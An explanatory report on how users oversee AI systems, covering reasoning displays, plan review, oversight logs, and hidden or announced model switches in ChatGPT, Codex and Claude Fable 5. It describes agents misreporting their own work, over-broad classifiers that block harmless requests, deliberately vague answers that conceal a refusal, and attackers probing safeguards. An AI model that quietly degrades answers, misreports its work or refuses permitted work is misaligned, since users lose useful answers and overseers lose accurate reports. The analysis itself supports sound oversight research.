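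The file names were still on the user's computer, in Claude Code's session logs. Tessl, a company that makes tools for coding agents, describes a program by an outside developer that reads these logs and rebuilds the list of reads, searches and edits. The dispute was therefore about the default display, which is all many users will look at. Cherny was right that a full list becomes unreadable over a long session. But users can spot problems from file names that they would miss in a count, such as an agent opening a folder of passwords during a job about invoices. The counts can also be wrong. On 18 February, Anthropic fixed a progress indicator that had overstated how many times an agent had used its tools.

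### Summaries of a model's reasoning

Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what appears to be a summary of this text instead of the text itself.

One reason for withholding a model's full reasoning is competition. Anthropic uses classifiers to block requests for Claude's word-for-word reasoning, and treats them as attempts at distillation (training another model on a stronger model's output). Users can still ask Claude why it did something, but they get a new explanation rather than the original record.

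Cherny explained that Claude Code hid the model's thinking from the screen "since most people don't look at it", and that skipping the thinking summaries reduced latency. Users could turn the summaries back on. In the travel-search experiments, a display made the same wait more acceptable, whereas here Anthropic removed a display to shorten the wait. Some users missed the display. One wrote on Hacker News that he had often seen the model list things it needed to look up and then not look them up, which was how he knew when to interrupt.

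Even the full text does not reliably show how a model reached its answer. Palod and colleagues cite evidence that written reasoning need not reflect the model's internal computation. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

Palod and colleagues tested how displaying a model's reasoning affects users' judgement. They gave high school graduates problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam, which few could solve themselves. Each person saw eight answers from a model, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for correctly judging which were right. The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five displays. The last column is calculated from the accuracy figures in the paper.

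| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| Full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is correct. Their figures support this only in part. The full reasoning made people accept many more right answers but hardly any more wrong ones. The summary, which is closest to what most users see, had little effect on either. Each percentage comes from about 100 judgements, so gaps of less than about 14 points could easily be due to chance.

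The table better supports a weaker claim, that displayed reasoning did not help people catch mistakes. People who saw the full reasoning still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. Those who saw arguments on both sides accepted the smallest share, though that could also be due to chance.

Other research on explanations is mixed. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) cites findings that people often judge an explanation by how plausible it seems rather than whether it is correct. In *LLM4Trust* (2026), 20 volunteers were more accurate and more confident in answering questions about whom to trust when they had a model's explanations. That result covers overall accuracy, so the explanations could still have misled people when the model was wrong.

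### Reviewing plans, checkpoints and finished work

A user who won't watch an agent can still review its plan beforehand. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and a simulated assistant that did six everyday tasks, such as booking flights and making credit card payments. About half the participants could edit the assistant's plans. In both that group and the rest, about half could correct the assistant's actions as it worked.

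Of the 121 people who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one. Three of the six plans needed no changes, and their average quality fell from 5.0 to between 4.3 and 4.8 out of 5 in the groups that could edit them. Editing improved one flawed plan, in which a single step combined two transactions and the assistant carried out only one of them. Correct results on that task rose from none to about 12 percent.

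Across all six tasks, the assistant succeeded 54 percent of the time with no help and 56 percent with help at both stages, a difference that could be chance. People who could edit plans also reported more mental effort, time pressure and frustration. Correcting actions along the way helped reliably in one task, where the assistant tended to pick an itinerary that didn't fit the request. In that task, corrections raised the success rate from about 5 to about 23 percent.

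People's trust was appropriate for 75 to 97 percent of the sound plans but only 3 to 27 percent of the flawed ones, which suggests that they trusted nearly any plan that looked reasonable. In *Cocoa* (2024), a laboratory study of joint planning with an agent, participants also accepted most proposed steps unchanged. Claude Code's users reject many plans, but getting involved in planning doesn't guarantee better plans, since He's participants often made good ones worse.

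Adding checkpoints in the middle of a job worked better than having people review the work only at the end. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) had 48 people supervise simulated agents that filled a shopping cart, edited an image or played a cooking game. They used a mathematical model to place the checkpoints where they would minimize the total expected time, including time spent checking, finding errors and redoing work.

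Checkpoints cut the average task time from 265 seconds to 229, or 13.5 percent, and 39 of the 48 participants preferred them. They reduced the time by about 29 percent when the agent's error came early in the task and by about 2 percent when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5 percent when the error came late.

The experiment probably overstates the benefit of checkpoints, because six of each person's seven trials contained an error. In the researchers' model, an agent gets each shopping step right 87.5 percent of the time, so it completes all eight steps correctly in 0.875⁸, or about 34 percent, of attempts. An agent that got 99 percent of steps right would do so in 92 percent of attempts, and most checkpoints would only slow it down. Participants also sat at the screen throughout, whereas in background work the agent could wait hours for a response at each checkpoint. Finally,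 the model placed checkpoints to save time, but a safety checkpoint has to come before any action the user can't undo.

Reviewing a job after the agent finishes is the easiest kind of oversight to fit around other work, but people miss many errors. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that participants often defended a wrong answer by saying the agent's process had seemed reasonable. In their second study, 12 people reviewed completed jobs using three kinds of summary. They judged 39 percent of the faulty results correctly with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65 percent with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the summaries, so differences in task difficulty may explain part of the gap.

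The researchers then built the checklist into a full interface and tested it on 12 new people. Those who caught an error did so about 40 seconds faster than with the ordinary display. Overall accuracy was 77 percent with the new interface and 73 percent with the ordinary display, which is not a meaningful difference in so small a study. But when people accepted a faulty result, their confidence averaged 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface, compared with 3.6 with the ordinary display.

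The green ticks beside the requirements may have contributed because they looked like the results of a check. The researchers had prepared them from the agent's own account, which nobody had checked, so a requirement got a tick whenever the agent had reported meeting it, even if it hadn't.

### Activity logs and oversight logs

An activity log records what an agent did. An oversight log records each check, with the item examined, the person or software that examined it, and the result. Most progress displays are versions of the first. Suppose the online shop's assistant spends ten minutes finding out what happened to order 123. Its activity log might read:

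| Time | Action |
|---|---|
| 14:02 | Looked up order 123 |
| 14:03 | Read the courier's tracking page |
| 14:08 | Emailed the courier's depot |
| 14:11 | Cancelled order 123 |
| 14:12 | Messaged the customer about the refund |

The oversight log for the same job might read:

| Time | Item | Checker | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:02 | Order lookup | None | Shop's rules require no check |
| 14:03 | Tracking page, for hidden instructions | Injection classifier, version 4 | Passed |
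| 14:07 | First draft of email, for personal data | Privacy classifier, version 2 | Blocked: customer's phone number |
| 14:08 | Second draft of email | Privacy classifier, version 2 | Passed |
| 14:11 | Cancellation | Customer | Approved after 40 seconds |
| 14:12 | Refund message, for personal data | Privacy classifier, version 2 | Timed out; message sent unchecked |

Someone who read only the activity log would see five sensible steps, but not that the agent had tried to send out a phone number or that the last message went out unchecked. If the shop had switched both classifiers off, the log could have looked the same.

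The software that runs the checks should write the oversight log, because an agent's own account can repeat its mistakes, as the green ticks did. The version numbers let an auditor look up how each classifier performed on planted examples.

Claude Code has kept parts of such a record. Anthropic added denied actions to the debug logs on 30 January 2026, but by 7 March the software wrote those logs only if the user turned them on. A user who wanted to know what had happened during a finished job would have needed to turn them on beforehand. Auto mode's list of recent denials provides only some of the missing information.

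Few customers would read a full oversight log, so the shop could keep it for its own staff and auditors. The notification needs to include only the exceptions: "Order 123 cancelled. We could not check our refund message for personal data before sending it."

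## Silent and announced model switches in ChatGPT and Claude

The shop's notification tells the customer that a check failed to run, but a customer may also want to know when a check changed their answer. OpenAI and Anthropic have both used safeguards that replaced or weakened the model behind an answer without telling the user.

### Sensitive messages in ChatGPT

In September 2025, ChatGPT users found that a model they hadn't chosen was answering some of their messages. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained that OpenAI was testing a "safety routing system" that could switch to GPT-5 or a reasoning model when a conversation touched on sensitive or emotional topics. The system decided whether to switch for each message, and ChatGPT would name the active model when asked.

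OpenAI wanted a more careful model to handle people in distress. According to The Decoder, an update had made an earlier model, GPT-4o, so agreeable that it affirmed destructive emotions, including suicidal ones, and OpenAI withdrew the update. The company first described the routing as protection for moments of "acute distress", but Turley's statement covered a much wider range of conversations. Users who tested the system reported that harmless personal messages also triggered it, though their tests don't show how often this happened.

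Paying subscribers were especially angry. They could select a model from a menu, but Nield reported in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* that they couldn't turn the routing off or easily tell when it happened. One subscriber called the menu "basically UI theater". Others found it patronizing that software decided which of their messages an adult model could answer.

Naming the model on request is a weak form of disclosure. Users have to suspect a switch before they ask, and because the routing worked on single messages, they would have to ask about each one. Users also reported that questions about the model's persona could trigger a switch, so asking may have changed the answer.

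Turley's statement gave no reason for leaving out a notice. A person who has just confided something painful might take a safety notice as a rejection, which would be a reason to word the notice carefully or delay it. That risk is a weaker reason for showing no notice to the many users who weren't in distress.

### A similar dispute over Codex

A similar dispute arose over OpenAI's coding models five months later. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the model as the first the company treated as highly capable in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), published the same day, announced stronger safeguards for all users and a pilot to give people doing defensive work more access.

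A week later, a subscriber complained on Hacker News in *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026). The model had suddenly become much slower and felt different, so the subscriber turned on the software's logs and found that the responses came from the older GPT-5.2. This happened even though they had already verified their identity for cybersecurity work. Some of the switches at the time apparently came from a bug that flagged the wrong people.

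*Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that by late April, Codex displayed a notice when it switched models. After repeated flags, OpenAI could also send all of a person's requests to the weaker model until they verified their identity or the restriction expired. The notice didn't make the classifier more accurate, and Vaughan found dozens of reports of false positives on the project's public issue tracker.

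The subscriber in February had two clues, the slower pace and the different feel, and might have missed a switch to an equally fast model with a similar style. The logs then confirmed the switch, but they would not have revealed a change if OpenAI had kept the same model and made its answers worse.

### Hidden and announced safeguards in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic planned to do this with Claude Fable 5, which it released on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 has more safeguards than Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model but was available only to vetted partners. Anthropic said in its launch post that if a classifier flagged a request related to cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation, Claude Opus 4.8 would answer instead and the user would always be told.

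Anthropic made these classifiers broad because more precise ones would have taken longer to build. As a result, most biology and chemistry requests went to Opus 4.8, including many harmless ones. Dianne Penn, a product manager at the company, called the approach "deliberately more conservative" in Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) and expected harmless requests to trigger fewer fallbacks over time.

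Anthropic handled requests about "frontier LLM development" (work on the most advanced language models) differently. According to the system card, Anthropic's 319-page report on the model's safety, Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but Anthropic would limit how useful the answers were, and the safeguard would "not be visible to the user" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (thezvi) quotes more of the passage, which says Anthropic could alter the user's prompt, adjust the model's internal activity as it wrote the answer, or use a version with a small amount of extra training. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes the hidden measure as a switch to a less capable model, but the original system card ruled out such a switch. The user would have seen a correctly labelled answer from Fable 5, but a worse one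 than the model could produce.

Anthropic said it restricted this work because its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to build competing models, and because it worried about helping other developers build dangerous systems without adequate safeguards. It later said it was also worried that foreign adversaries would use Claude to improve their AI chips.

Critics found the passage within hours of the release. Goldman (2026) quotes several of them in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, found it "appalling" to lose access to the best models in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House technology policy adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage" and thought it strengthened the case that companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, joked about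 a model that would help with Alzheimer's disease but become "a bit dumb" about the AI part of the work.

Anthropic reversed the policy the next day and apologized for making "the wrong tradeoff". By 11 June it had revised its *System Card* (2026) to say that requests about frontier development would also fall back to Opus 4.8. Users of Claude's own apps would see a notice, and developers using the API would be given a reason.

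The critics Goldman quotes were reacting to a paragraph in a document, and none of them had noticed a weakened answer. If Anthropic had left that paragraph out, it might have received no complaints. A low number of complaints about a hidden safeguard is therefore almost no evidence that users would accept it.

### The share of traffic and the share of sessions

Anthropic estimated before the release that the hidden measure would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. According to the launch post, announced fallbacks occurred in fewer than 5 percent of sessions in early data. The two percentages aren't directly comparable because a session can contain many requests.

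Suppose Fable 5 receives 1 million requests in 100,000 sessions. The hidden measure would weaken about 300 answers, in at most 300 sessions (0.3 percent). Announced fallbacks could occur in nearly 5,000 sessions. The 8 percent that Artificial Analysis reported is a share of benchmark tasks, not of requests or sessions in ordinary use.

The 0.03 percent figure also understates how much the hidden measure would have affected the people it targeted. Anthropic expected the affected traffic to come mostly from fewer than 0.1 percent of organizations. If 1,000 organizations sent 1,000 requests each, and one of them sent all 300 affected requests, that organization would get weakened answers to 30 percent of its requests. Organizations that develop AI probably send more requests than average, so the true share would be lower, but their researchers could still have encountered the measure every day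 without knowing it.

### Anthropic's argument for hiding a safeguard

Anthropic explained its original choice in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced. Set out step by step, with the reasoning it leaves implicit, the argument is:

1. If a safeguard is visible, an attacker can see which requests it blocks and keep changing them until one gets through.
2. To withstand this, a visible safeguard has to block more than the clearly dangerous requests.
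3. A broader safeguard blocks more harmless requests, so it produces more false positives.
4. A hidden safeguard gives attackers less to learn from, so it can be narrower, produce fewer false positives and be ready sooner.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the company blocks so that someone who gets slightly past the classifier reaches only those requests. The margin works by creating false positives, and Anthropic made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

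A visible block gives an attacker information, and hiding the safeguard doesn't remove all of that information, since an attacker who knows the subject may notice that an answer is poor. Anthropic had also published the topics that the hidden safeguard covered. Concealment would mostly have made probing slower and less certain, which may still have some value.

The step from probing to breadth is weaker, because a company can make probing harder in other ways. At launch, Anthropic didn't charge developers for input when a classifier blocked a request before any answer appeared. It now charges for such blocks in biology, distillation and frontier development, and Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* says this is to disrupt "coordinated attacks on our safeguards". Charging makes every attempt cost money without hiding anything, though honest users also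 pay for the classifier's mistakes.

According to the same page, these three categories had the lowest false positive rates as of September 2026. The safeguard on frontier development was therefore among Anthropic's most accurate only three months after it became visible. Anthropic hasn't published the rates, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the hidden version would have made even fewer mistakes. But a visible safeguard can evidently be narrowed over time. This supports Anthropic's point that visible safeguards take time to get right, and it means the main argument for hiding them is that a model can be released sooner.

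### The cost of a loss that users can't see

The critics argue that a visible notice lets people respond when a safeguard makes a mistake. Someone who sees a fallback notice knows that Opus 4.8 wrote the answer and can judge it accordingly. They can also report the error, rephrase the request, apply for wider access or use another company's model. Someone who unknowingly gets a deliberately weakened answer has no reason to do any of this.

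Users may also draw the wrong conclusion from an answer that a hidden safeguard has weakened. For example, an engineer might ask for a faster way to train a model across many computers, try the weakened suggestion, find no improvement and decide that the idea doesn't work. If the model had refused, the engineer would have looked for help elsewhere instead of abandoning a good idea.

Anthropic could reply that few people would be in this position. That is true if the classifier is as narrow as Anthropic claimed, but the harm also depends on how much time each mistake wastes, and a hidden mistake can waste more. Suppose, using invented figures, that a hidden safeguard wrongly weakens 10 answers in a million, while a visible one wrongly redirects 100. If each visible mistake takes 3 minutes to deal with and each hidden one wastes 4 hours, users lose 5 hours to the visible safeguard and 40 to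 the hidden one. The hidden safeguard would do less harm only if each of its mistakes wasted less than 30 minutes.

Hidden safeguards are also harder to correct. Anthropic asks users to report requests that its classifiers block by mistake, and uses the reports to make the classifiers more precise. Users can't report a mistake they never see, so Anthropic would have had to find the hidden safeguard's false positives on its own. A company that receives few reports might also take this as evidence that the safeguard rarely makes mistakes.

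Once people working on AI know that a model's answers may be deliberately weakened without notice, they have reason to wonder about every disappointing answer, including those that were unaffected. Announced fallbacks avoid this problem if users believe that the company announces all of them.

A visible notice addresses the objection to secrecy, but some critics objected to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic could use its best model for frontier research while preventing others from doing so. Willison welcomed the visible version but thought Anthropic should drop the restriction altogether. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* says Anthropic had legitimate reasons for the restriction but calls hiding it "a serious mistake".

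### Ratings of refusals and vague answers

Users might nonetheless prefer a quietly weakened answer to an honest refusal. *Let Them Down Easy!* tested a similar idea with 480 Americans. Each person put eight prepared questions to chatbots while playing an assigned role, producing 3,840 sets of ratings in total. For one question, they requested classic jokes, either as a humorist compiling a book or as someone looking for material to offend people.

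Half of the replies answered the question in full. The others were outright refusals, refusals with a reason, suggestions of a safer topic, or what the researchers call partial compliance. Partially compliant replies sound cooperative and stay on the subject but are deliberately vague, without any indication that something has been left out. The table shows average ratings out of 7, calculated from the paper's statistical model.

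| Reply | Satisfaction | Transparency | Would use again | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.52 | 5.35 | 5.49 | 2.30 |
| Vague partial answer | 4.11 | 4.41 | 4.28 | 3.41 |
| Refusal with a reason | 2.84 | 4.25 | 3.30 | 4.61 |
| Safer topic suggested | 2.78 | 3.58 | 3.24 | 4.57 |
| Outright refusal | 2.07 | 2.72 | 2.51 | 5.15 |

The vague answer lowered satisfaction by 1.41 points compared with a full answer, while an outright refusal lowered it by 3.45. Giving a reason for the refusal recovered less than a point. The researchers conclude that partial compliance is the best way to refuse, but the nine language models they tested rarely used it.

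The transparency ratings are a reason to be careful with that advice. Participants rated the vague answer about as transparent as a refusal with a stated reason, although the vague answer concealed that it was a refusal. They were judging how open the chatbot seemed about what it chose to disclose, and people can't mark a reply down for an omission they haven't noticed. A company that relied on such ratings could conclude that it had been open with users when it had misled them.

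Participants rated each reply immediately and didn't need the information for anything. An engineer who discovers days later that an answer was useless might give a much lower rating. Participants were also playing roles, and the researchers could not confirm that they stayed in character. The study didn't measure whether vague answers withheld what a malicious person would need, so it doesn't show how well such answers protect anyone.

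People preferred full answers even when playing someone with bad intentions, so satisfaction doesn't show which requests a model should refuse. The experiment also included nothing like Claude's visible fallback, which gives a complete answer from a weaker model and tells the user so. A vague answer with a sentence saying what it left out might keep much of the higher satisfaction without the deception, but the experiment didn't test this.

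### False positives after the switches became visible

Anthropic had warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the new classifiers. Complaints about its announced fallbacks had already begun. *Les chercheurs en cybersécurité sont mécontents des mesures de sécurité*, an article in the French technology press, reported that simple tasks such as analysing code triggered the filters. Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

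Users then had little time to get used to the visible version. On 12 June the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 after Amazon researchers reported a way around its cybersecurity safeguards, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone. It returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

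Biology users had the most reason to complain, because the launch classifier had blocked nearly all of their questions. Constantin (2026) writes in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the blocking had become a running joke and that some users' sessions had stopped mid-task.

In August, Anthropic cut biology fallbacks by about 85 percent in its own tests. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, consulted experts and retrained it. Questions about symptoms, laboratory results and schoolwork became much less likely to trigger a fallback. Fable 5 still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5, so it remained unsuitable for professional biology research.

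The 85 percent reduction covers all biology fallbacks, mistaken and justified. Suppose the old classifier triggered 1,000 fallbacks, of which 100 were justified, and the new one triggers 150. If the new one still catches all 100 justified cases, the share of fallbacks that are false positives drops from nine in ten to one in three. The notices then become worth reading, like browser warnings that are usually right. But if it catches only 50 of those cases and still triggers 150 fallbacks, the reduction is also 85 percent. Anthropic says it verified that the classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but gave no figure for how much the classifier misses.

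Anthropic may also have lost business because of the friction. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. He was commenting on the September release of Fable 5.1, with which Anthropic promised some users roughly 60 percent fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. His account is secondhand and includes no numbers, but it concerns whether people keep using a product, for which the refusal experiment had only participants' answers.

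*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55 percent fewer requests in early tests in November. Anthropic says the safeguards are as strong as before. Users will notice fewer blocks, but they have no way to judge Anthropic's claim.

### The notice, the label and the off switch

When a classifier in Claude's own apps flags a request to Fable 5 or 5.1, an Opus model answers it in the same conversation. The app shows a notice of the switch and labels the answer with the model that wrote it. The conversation then stays with Opus until the user switches back, so one false positive can affect many later answers. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes the same notice and label for Opus 5 and 5.5.

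Even with a notice, users may not be able to tell what caused the switch. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and its memory of earlier conversations. When someone asks for a summary of a long document, a paragraph they haven't read could trigger a switch. Anthropic suggests editing the earlier message before switching back to Fable 5, but this helps only if the message caused the switch.

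Users can turn off a setting called "Switch models when a message is flagged". The safeguard stays on, but flagged conversations then pause, as described earlier for background jobs, instead of switching to another model. The number of users who turn the setting off would therefore show how many prefer a pause to a model switch, not how many reject the classifier.

Developers who build products on Claude decide what their customers see. A flagged request from their software falls back to another model only if the developer has set this up. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, explain that if the classifier blocked a streamed answer before any text appeared, the stream began with the weaker model's answer and contained no event marking the switch. Later requests in the same conversation could also go straight to the weaker model without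 a marker.

The record that Anthropic's service returns with each completed answer still identified the model that wrote it. The online shop could use this record to label the answer. If it didn't, a customer asking about order 123 would get a weaker model's answer without notice, even though Anthropic had disclosed the switch to the shop.
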